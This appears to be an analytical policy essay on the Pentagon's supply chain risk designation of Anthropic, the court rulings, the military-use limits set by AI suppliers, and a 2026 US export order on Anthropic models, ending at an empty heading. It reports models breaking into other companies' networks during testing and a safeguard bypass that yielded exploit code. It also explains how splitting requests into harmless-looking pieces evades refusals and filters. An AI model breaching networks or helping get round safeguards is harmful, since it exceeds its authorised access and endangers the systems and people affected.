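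On March 2, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum describing how Anthropic had gone from a "manageable" business negotiation to an "unacceptable national security threat". He cited the company's insistence on limits beyond those in the law, its supposed approval role, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and its question about the operation. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and the company received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael had sent Amodei another draft of the contract and told him, "I think we are very close here."

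The department's chief information officer then gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department. The California court dates this order March 5, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates it March 6, based on the D.C. Circuit's opinion.

### Two designations under two laws

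Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 ("the defense statute"), lets the Secretary of Defense keep a supplier out of sensitive national security systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 ("the 2018 Act"). Both laws define "supply chain risk," and small differences in wording determined the outcome of much of the litigation.

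| | Defense statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
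| Ruling | Struck down, August 27 | Upheld 2–1, September 25 |

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. Vincent reported that Michael told a defense conference in September that the company had shopped for a friendly court in California. Michael said the D.C. Circuit case was more important and called that court "more of a national security-oriented forum".

The early rulings gave him some reason to think so. On March 26 Lin suspended the directives and the designation under the defense statute. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that an American company could become a potential saboteur by disagreeing with the government (Washington Examiner, *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*, 2026). On April 8 three appeals judges declined to suspend the other designation, under the 2018 Act, which stayed in force. They weighed a "relatively contained risk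 of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*).

### The California ruling

Lin began with Congress's concern in 2010, when it wrote the defense statute, that a globalised technology industry left the Pentagon's systems open to attack. The Pentagon's instructions from 2012 describe the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Against that background, Lin held that a supplier that openly enforces limits in its contract is not an adversary committing sabotage. According to National Law Review, her test was whether the conduct was hostile, and good-faith enforcement of usage restrictions was not.

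Lin found that Hegseth would have gone too far even if Anthropic had met the definition. The defense statute lets him exclude a supplier from certain sensitive systems, but not bar it from other agencies or make every military contractor stop dealing with it. He also had to find in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He signed a statement to that effect, but nothing in the government's file showed that anyone had considered an alternative. The department conceded procedural errors, and Lin ruled that they were serious enough to matter.

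To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The Northern District of California found all three in the officials' own statements. Hegseth had complained of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had cited the company's conduct in the press as one reason for calling it a risk.

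The government then had to show that it would have done the same, not merely that it could have, if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Lin found that it had failed to show this, for two main reasons. First, the Pentagon had accepted similar limits for two years, during which its counterintelligence agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance. Second, government lawyers had argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its model whatever the contract said, a fear that signing the "all lawful uses" term would not have removed.

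Lin also found that the government had violated due process by labeling the company a security risk without first giving it a chance to respond, and had shown no urgency that could justify this. But her remedy was limited. She wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and she rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. The Pentagon may therefore refuse to buy any model that comes with limits, and it lost in California because of what it did to Anthropic after deciding not to buy.

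### How the D.C. Circuit read "manipulate"

The appeals judges had signalled which way they were leaning at the hearing on May 19. Judge Gregory Katsas said that even without the angry rhetoric and the talk of a kill switch, the Pentagon would still have a concern: "The model is unpredictable." Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) notes that this is true of AI models in general. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, stressed trust and a "very real prospect of new red lines".

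Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. The case depended on the meaning of "otherwise manipulate" in the 2018 Act. Anthropic argued that Congress had ill-intentioned acts in mind, because the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" come just before. The majority disagreed and read "manipulate" in the plain sense of arranging, operating or controlling something, which a person can do with good or bad intentions.

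Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude to prevent certain tasks. On this argument, such training counts as manipulating the product because it controls how the product works. Claude had refused government tasks before, and Anthropic was insisting on limits that the department rejected. The department could therefore reasonably fear that a future Claude would refuse work that the department considered authorised and necessary.

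The majority said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the statute depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. It had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since the defense statute uses the words "adversary" and "subvert", which more clearly imply hostility. The two courts therefore don't formally contradict each other on what the laws mean.

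Anthropic's strongest factual point, that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, mattered little under this reading. The company had shown this in California, but Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority still found a covered risk because the model's training alone could constrain the department's operations.

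The majority also accepted that the department had no reasonable milder option. Checking Claude's uses system by system would have been slow, costly and uncertain, so Hegseth could choose what the court called a "clean break". Anthropic complained that the designation marked it as a security threat, but the judges replied that ending its contracts for the same stated reasons would have hurt its reputation just as much. They also pointed to reports that the company's valuation had since passed $900 billion. The department had skipped steps that the 2018 Act requires before a designation, but the majority called this harmless because following them would not have changed the decision.

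The D.C. Circuit and the California court reached opposite conclusions on free speech from largely the same events. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company advocated AI safety. The judges noted that the Pentagon had put up with that advocacy for years and had kept trying to make a deal. The refusal probably did cause the break, but the judges' account is less convincing on why the relationship ended the way it did. Michael wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic's behaviour in the press had raised its risk level, so the publicity probably made the punishment harsher.

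The majority's reasoning also has a gap between the contract and the model, because the two bans were only contract terms. They would create a risk inside the software only if the company trained them into a later version and the department's tests missed it. The majority thought this a reasonable fear, and Lin did not. They differed partly because the D.C. Circuit was unwilling to second-guess the executive branch's judgement at all. The majority wrote that it is for the President and the Secretary of War to decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

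### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush nominee, dissented. She relied on a common rule for reading statutes, under which a catch-all phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the items before it. She argued that "otherwise manipulate", which follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the statute, should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government call any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing restrictions the government dislikes, even lawful ones applied in good faith.

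Her reading seems a better match for the kind of threat the list describes. A supplier that tells its customer in writing what the product may not do, and offers to help the customer leave, has not deceived anyone. The majority's best reply is that a refusal harms a commander's operation just as much when the supplier meant well.

On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or by the full court. The company argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). It also says that Hegseth denied it its right to notice and a chance to respond, that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's earlier due process decisions, and that the judges ignored plain evidence of retaliation. A week later former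 CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the court to take the case (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. That argument is hard to reconcile with a definition that covers "any person" who shapes how a product works, whatever the motive. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three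 cases are a weak basis for a forecast, but a split panel and a broad new reading of a statute tend to attract a full court's attention.

For now, Lin's injunction blocks the designation under the defense statute, but the 2018 Act still lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work. The ban for civilian agencies is no longer in force. Relations between Trump and Amodei had also improved a little by September, when Trump had Amodei to dinner, according to Business Today.

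### Would the same reasoning exclude an international supplier?

Suppose several states set up a joint civilian project, and it trains its model to refuse to help choose targets because the members want a civilian tool. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 Act, the project would have manipulated its product, even if its intentions were good. If the members also had to approve each new version jointly, the Pentagon could fear "new red lines" from each of them.

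But the ruling applies US procurement law to a single contract dispute, so it does not affect what the Japanese or Canadian armed forces may buy. Even in the United States, the 2018 Act allows the government to exclude a supplier but does not require it to. The Pentagon has also been more flexible than the majority's reasoning would suggest. It has a contract with OpenAI under which the company runs its own protective software on classified networks. The supplier in this case had refused, while the country was at war, a term that the Pentagon called essential. A supplier that settled its limits with the Pentagon before signing would be in a different position.

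If the project gave the Pentagon its model's weights and permission to retrain them, the Pentagon could remove an unwanted refusal itself. The government would then probably find it harder to argue that it had to ban the supplier.

Even if Anthropic wins in the full court, the Pentagon could still keep out an international supplier that rejects "any lawful use" terms. Hegseth's memorandum requires those terms in every contract for AI services, and both rulings leave the Pentagon free to refuse a seller that won't agree. A supplier designated under the 2018 Act also loses the business that comes from contractors' work for the department.

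A supplier owned by several governments would find it harder than a US company does to sign a term allowing every lawful use, because its owners' laws differ. Most countries have joined the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, but the United States has not. If a US officer asks the model to plan a minefield, the use may be lawful for him and unlawful for the governments that own the supplier. Those governments could agree that each military follows its own country's law, but some of them would then be helping to build a tool for acts they have banned at home.

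The argument about authority also changes when the supplier belongs to governments. Elected governments have a better claim than company executives to decide how force is used. But they have no authority over another country's army, and Hegseth is unlikely to prefer a foreign government's veto to a San Francisco company's. If a rival of the United States were a member, the word "adversary" in the defense statute might also apply, and Lin's ruling would then offer much less protection.

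Michael also complained that the Pentagon had relied on a single model. An "all lawful uses" term does not solve that problem. A military can solve it by keeping several suppliers and building systems in which it can swap one model for another, which Hegseth's memorandum also requires. The Pentagon could then use an international supplier's model for the tasks that supplier allows and another model for the rest. It would have to relax its contract rule to do so, but it would have much less reason to fear the supplier's veto.

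## The case that suppliers may keep limits on military use

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions but denied that this obliged the company to sell Claude for all of them. A government's authority over its armed forces does not entitle it to a particular company's product, and a buyer who dislikes a seller's conditions can go to a competitor. Software companies routinely restrict how customers use their products, and the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's restrictions for two years. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that funds the Pentagon, called the two remaining limits "commonsense policies" in *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026).

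Most licence terms protect the seller from copying or lawsuits, but Anthropic's limits concerned how a state uses force and watches its citizens. The comparison with ordinary commerce shows that a supplier may refuse to sell, but not why the Pentagon should want the limits. Anthropic's defenders argue that it should want them because a developer knows where its model fails and because the law hasn't caught up with what the technology can do.

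### What the developer knows about its model

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published the day before the Pentagon's deadline, Amodei (2026) argued that today's frontier models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, meaning those that choose and attack targets with no human involved. He wrote that he would not knowingly sell a product that put American troops and civilians at risk. He also wrote that fully autonomous weapons need guardrails that don't exist yet, because without proper oversight nobody can rely on them to show the judgement of trained soldiers. He didn't oppose these weapons in principle. He called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defense of democracy, and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too.

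A developer has good evidence of how its model fails, both from its own tests and from use by many customers. Suppose a model misidentifies a vehicle once in a thousand reports. An analyst who checks its work will probably catch the mistake, but in a weapon that fires by itself, the same error rate would mean about ten wrong targets in ten thousand attacks.

But developers don't know everything about their models. According to The Intercept, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed this summer that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute cited these incidents as reason to doubt that the developers are fit to design guardrails at all. The break-ins still support Amodei's narrower claim, since a model that behaves in ways its developer didn't expect during testing is poorly suited to controlling a weapon.

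The two sides disagreed more about who should judge the models' reliability than about how reliable they are. In her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* of March 2026, Judge Rita Lin summarised the Pentagon's position as being that it, rather than a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools. A Pentagon directive already requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon tests well, it can treat the developer's warning as advice and make its own decision. The warning deserves more weight if the Pentagon lacks the staff to test, as its AI office did in early 2026.

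If a supplier limits military use because its models are unreliable, the limit should end once the models improve. Amodei offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve them, and wrote that it had not accepted the offer. But he named no test that a model would have to pass before he lifted the limit, so the Pentagon could not know how long the limit would last.

### Where the law lags

Amodei's second limit covered mass surveillance of Americans. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but he worried that the US government can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and until recently nobody had the staff to piece together millions of them. A capable model could do it automatically and produce a full picture of any person's life.

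Suppose an agency buys a year of phone location records for a city of a million people. Human analysts might follow a few hundred residents, but a model could write a page on every one, covering where they worship, whom they visit at night and which protests they attended. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* imagines a model that searches all the messages in a large database and gives each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score, which the post considers lawful today.

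Emil Michael called both of Anthropic's concerns "red herrings" in an interview with Pirate Wires. He pointed out that AI companies themselves buy databases and scrape the internet on a huge scale, and thought it "sort of nuts" that they would forbid the Pentagon to do the same. His complaint about consistency is fair, but a profile built from such data is more dangerous in the hands of a government, which has police and prosecutors.

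Developers have no special expertise in how much privacy Americans should have, though their engineers may know better than a general how often a model makes mistakes. The best defence of their limit on surveillance is that it keeps the question open until Congress answers it, which may take a long time. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) warned that without new laws, the companies' contracts could remain open to loopholes and workarounds.

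One company's limit can't restrain a military for long, because it applies only to that company's product. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's last refusal. A supplier's limit on surveillance therefore protects people only if most of its competitors keep the same limit.

### Five ways to hold a limit

A supplier can write its limit into the contract, train the model to refuse, run separate filters, keep the model in a cloud, or station its own engineers with the customer. A contract term makes the forbidden use a breach, so the supplier can end the contract or sue, but only if it finds out about it.

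A model trained to refuse certain requests can do so without human monitoring, but it can judge a request only from what the user tells it. It may decline to tell an analyst which fuel depot to destroy, but she can work out the answer by asking separately for each depot's capacity and the brigade's daily fuel consumption, which both look harmless. Mass surveillance is even harder to recognise, because each request may ask only for a summary of one person's travel records.

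Filters, which OpenAI calls classifiers, are separate programs that can read a user's prompt before the model gets it and the model's answer before the user sees it. They can block an exchange or flag it for a person to review. A supplier can update a filter without retraining the model. If the filter also keeps records across requests, it could detect that someone has ordered ten thousand similar profiles, even though the model handles each one separately.

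Cloud-only delivery keeps the model in a data centre and off "edge" devices, such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device, and that its cloud-only agreement therefore rules such weapons out. The argument is plausible for a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio, but less convincing for a system in which a model at headquarters picks targets and sends them to weapons over a network.

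Engineers with security clearances can see how staff use the model, at least where the military lets them work. But they are there mainly to help, and an engineer who saw a forbidden use in a classified setting could not freely describe it to colleagues who lack clearance.

An air gap weakens some of these methods much more than others.

| Method | What remains behind an air gap |
| --- | --- |
| Contract term | The promise remains, but the supplier can't see a breach from outside |
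| Trained refusal | It remains unless the customer can retrain the model |
| Filters | The software can still run, but the supplier gets no alerts and needs the customer's help to update it |
| Cloud-only delivery | An isolated cloud can still keep the model off weapons, but the supplier loses remote access |
| Cleared engineers | They remain for as long as the customer admits them |

A model's trained refusal is the only safeguard that keeps working behind an air gap without the customer's cooperation. It suits requests that look objectionable on their own, but would do little against surveillance built from many innocent-looking requests. On the Pentagon's classified networks, OpenAI presumably needs staff with security clearances to bring in updates to its filters. If so, the filters depend on its engineers' access to the building.

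### Whether the supplier can check

Accounts differ on how much of this Anthropic had in place. Drawing on public and private sources, the blogger thezvi wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Claude Gov came with refusals, filters that could block or flag requests, and on-site engineers who could monitor queries. But Anthropic gave sworn evidence in court that it could neither block nor see the Pentagon's prompts. The sworn evidence is stronger, although Anthropic gave it when it needed to show that it had no control.

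That defence against the charge of sabotage also weakened Anthropic's assurance to the public. The company wrote in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that, to the best of its knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected a single government mission, but a supplier that can't see the missions has little evidence of whether they were affected.

The strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren is the clearest example of a supplier not knowing how its model was used, because Amodei did not know whether Claude had played a part. Anthropic's limits might have permitted Claude's involvement, since they allowed it to help with targeting as long as a human made the decision. To tell whether a use was permitted, Anthropic would have needed to know whether an officer had reviewed the model's suggestion or merely clicked to accept it.

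A supplier with no access to classified operations has to trust its customer. Better monitoring would have given Amodei an answer, but it would also have let a private company see into those operations, which the Pentagon would have had more reason to fear than a contract term.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI published three red lines with its February agreement: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring of citizens. The contract nevertheless lets the Pentagon use the model for "all lawful purposes". The weapons clause bars the model from independently controlling autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon could in principle loosen this limit by changing its own policy.

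OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. The passages OpenAI published cite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, January 25, 2023, which supports this reading for the directive's testing requirement. The clause about when a human must keep control gives no date. Unpublished parts of the contract may settle the point.

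The surveillance terms became stronger within days. On March 2 OpenAI added wording that bars deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Amodei had specifically worried about purchased data. Near the end of its talks with Anthropic, the Pentagon had proposed removing a clause on bulk data, according to Coinlive's summary of an internal memo by Amodei. If the summary is accurate, the Pentagon gave OpenAI in March something close to what it had just refused Anthropic.

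The OpenAI wording still leaves room for disagreement. It bans "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so an agency could claim that it collected Americans' records while looking for someone else. It also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which a Pentagon lawyer might read as limiting the ban to what is already illegal.

A US official described OpenAI's deal as the compromise that Anthropic had rejected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. Anthropic said the last wording it received "made virtually no progress" on either limit (Fortune, 2026). Both accounts can be true if the Pentagon offered the companies similar wording and they valued it differently. OpenAI could accept weaker contract language because it also kept full discretion over its filters.

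Press reports suggest that Google accepted looser terms in April, in a contract that The Information first described. Under the reported terms, the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", which could permit surveillance that a human supervises. 9to5Google reports that Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". More than 600 Google employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*.

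Google has also limited its military work by turning down some projects. Tom's Hardware reports that in February, after an internal ethics review, Google left a $100 million Pentagon competition to build swarms of autonomous drones that take spoken commands. A company that declines a project doesn't need to veto or monitor how the military uses it, but declining gives the company no say in what the military later does with the general-purpose model it did sell.

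Much less is public about xAI. Fortune (2026) reports that xAI, OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all agreed to terms similar to Google's. OpenAI's terms differ from Google's in at least one important way, because OpenAI says it controls its own safety software while Google reportedly has to adjust its filters on request. In March, Michael said he wanted to give every supplier "the same exact terms" (Fortune, 2026). He doesn't seem to have done so, unless the contracts are more alike than the companies' descriptions suggest.

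### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

OpenAI's control over its model's refusals came into dispute later in the year. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes P00003, an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 contract that the government released in a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The required deliverables included "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document that both sides signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

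OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had never agreed to such language. He said the Pentagon proposed it in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. But The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received were marked as drafts.

The government's lawyer in the case first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard that confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Days later, the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no firm date. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" and promised a full account, then stopped replying.

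The Pentagon's later statement was that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. This leaves open whether it once appeared in a contract that a newer version has replaced. The version of February 27 has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out all of its text. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, so it isn't a disinterested party, but it quotes both sides' denials at length.)

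Everyone agrees that the Pentagon asked for minimal refusals, but it is uncertain whether OpenAI ever signed the clause. The lawyer's first answer suggests that it did, though the lawyer would have given the same answer if relying on a mislabelled file. The final version of P00003 would probably show whether OpenAI signed.

It is also unclear what the phrase would have required. Khlaaf thinks it probably means few or no safeguards. A milder reading is possible, because the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to rank targets for drone strikes, and a military planner may lawfully need such help. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse less often but kept its two limits. OpenAI could likewise have reduced refusals and kept its red lines, but they would then have depended more on its filters and contract.

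### Would an international body have more leverage?

Almost all the public evidence about which limits a military will accept comes from one buyer, the Pentagon. It first accepted outright bans from Anthropic on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's contract also ruled out "lethal" or "kinetic" uses. In 2026 the Pentagon rejected any ban that went further than the law. It still agreed to limits that mostly restate the law or its own policy, and according to OpenAI, it accepted filters that the supplier controls.

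The filters are a surprising concession by the Pentagon, because OpenAI's software might stop an officer in the middle of a task, which Anthropic's contract could not do. Perhaps the Pentagon objected less to software that blocks requests than to a company that claimed the right to say what is allowed. It also needed to replace Claude quickly, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". By the time Google signed in April, the Pentagon had other suppliers, and it got Google's promise to adjust the filters. These two contracts suggest, but can't prove, that a supplier's leverage shrinks as competitors sign up.

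An international body that sold frontier models would have some advantages over a company in keeping limits on military use. The US government could threaten to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, but that law would be much less useful against a body based abroad and backed by governments. Member states could fund the body if it lost a large customer. They could also write its limits into a treaty, which would address the complaint that vendors change their rules whenever their leadership or market changes.

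But if a multinational body supplied the model, several foreign governments would share the veto. An officer who wanted an exception might have to wait for officials from several governments instead of one company lawyer, and any of them might refuse for reasons unrelated to the operation. The body would also find it harder to check how the military used the model. The Pentagon can clear an American engineer to work beside its analysts, but it would probably not admit staff who answer to other governments, or let those governments run filters that read its prompts. The body could bargain harder than a company before signing, but it would know less afterward about what the customer did. It would have to rely on the model's trained refusals, the contract, and its power to withhold the next version.

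Its strength would also vary by customer. The United States could reject the body's limits and buy from OpenAI or Google. A member state with no frontier developer of its own would find it harder to reject them, but it would have taken part in writing them. It could have insisted at the start on the military uses it cared about most, which a company's customers can rarely do.

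## The case for national military models

The supplier's own rules and the law of its home country both limit what a military can do with a model. People who want national military models worry mostly about the law, because the home government can order the supplier, with little warning, to stop serving foreigners. A contract with a foreign defence ministry can't prevent this, because it doesn't bind the home government, and the supplier will break the contract if it has to do so to obey the law.

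Suppose a French army analyst uses an American model to ask about an enemy brigade's fuel depots. France and the United States may agree about the brigade's country today but disagree when the brigade starts to move, which is when the analyst most needs an answer. Supporters of national models conclude that a military should depend only on models that no foreign government can take away, by which they usually mean models that their own country builds or commissions.

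In June 2026 the US government began doing this to its allies, and continued for 18 days. Until then, a sceptic could reply that no government had done so. Kim (2026), in *Mythos Export Controls?*, reports that the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said on June 16 that France needed its own AI tools because it could not depend on the goodwill of partners.

### The order of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing security flaws. The company says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, which makes it valuable for both defending networks and breaking into them.

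On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telling it to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter also covered "deemed exports". Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore needed a licence even to give a German engineer in its San Francisco office access to either model.

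The order did not apply to American users, but Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that evening. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

The government acted after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic called the finding narrow and said that other public models could do the same. It later reported that all eight models it tested, including an open-weight one from China, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it wanted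 the order lifted. If the results are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get from other models. But the order also withheld Mythos 5 from allies, and by Anthropic's own account no other model matched Mythos 5.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company now needs a licence for something. No parliament or court has to approve such a letter, and foreign customers get no warning. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a congressional hearing that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). An allied military therefore couldn't count on its friends in the Pentagon to hear of such an order in time to object.

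The order's legality is doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had issued three opinions since 2009 under which remote use of cloud software was not an export. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on June 23.

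A court victory might protect foreigners who use a model over the internet, but it would probably do less for a foreign military that wants to run the model on its own premises. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who only receives answers never sees the underlying technology, whereas access to the weights probably counts as a release of that technology. US export law therefore most clearly covers the delivery method that gives a foreign military the most control.

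### Which allies lost access

Many reports said that the order cut off the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and some said it also cut off NATO. ENISA had been offered access but did not yet have it when the order came. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on June 1 that Anthropic had decided to let the agency into Glasswing. European Commission officials had flown to San Francisco in late May to negotiate the terms. After the order, ENISA learned that it would not get access, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

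NATO may well have lost some access, but the evidence is thinner. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists NATO among the Glasswing members that lost access, without citing any official or NATO body. The same sentence wrongly counts ENISA as a member that already had access.

Britain reportedly asked for an exemption and failed to get one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* traces the much-repeated phrase "zero chance" to one unnamed source in The Telegraph. The phrase may make the refusal sound more hostile than it was. US officials had indicated that they were more likely to lift the order for everyone than for Britain alone, and they later lifted it for everyone.

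The order also hurt the United States. Parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), although the agency may have kept earlier versions. Some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, still had the older Mythos Preview.

The foreigners affected were mostly companies, private users and organizations that wanted to use Mythos to defend networks. No reported case involves a foreign army losing a model in the middle of an operation. The episode shows that the US government can cut allies off and will do so for a fairly minor reason. It is weaker evidence of how much a military would suffer, because few allied forces seem to have depended on these two models three days after their release.

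### How the order ended

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Anthropic described the organisations as American. Fable 5 stayed blocked. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to change the list "at any time".

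Four days later he withdrew the order completely, writing on X that "a license is no longer required" (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1. Anthropic said it had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also promised to give the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to reserve computing power for government tests.

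This settlement gave Washington more influence over future releases, and foreign customers had no part in it. ENISA could not start testing Mythos 5 until September. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency still couldn't use, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The article does not attribute this second delay to the US government. Whatever the cause, a customer without its own model can regain access and still be a version behind.

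OpenAI was also affected. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the company first released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request. Buying from both companies would have protected a foreign military against a dispute with one of them, but not against a US government decision that applied to both.

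Even so, the immediate damage to Europe was small. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), a commentary published a week into the ban, argued that other models could do most of the same work and that European governments had not yet built American models deeply into their administration. It also predicted that the ban would end soon, partly because Anthropic needed its foreign engineers. Both judgements hold up well. But Anthropic's need for those engineers protects allies only by accident. If the Commerce Department had exempted Anthropic's staff from the start, the company could have tolerated a long ban on everyone else more easily.

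The Pentagon's experience with Claude suggests how a longer ban would affect a military that depends on one model. The Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude, even with several other American suppliers available. An ally in the same position could not have changed models within 18 days and would have had to wait, hoping for the ban to end.

Allied politicians drew different lessons from these events. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was calmer. He said that "nobody's done anything wrong in this situation" but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg Government's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). Diversifying is a more modest aim than building a national military model, and a country can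 do it partly with foreign suppliers.

### France's programme

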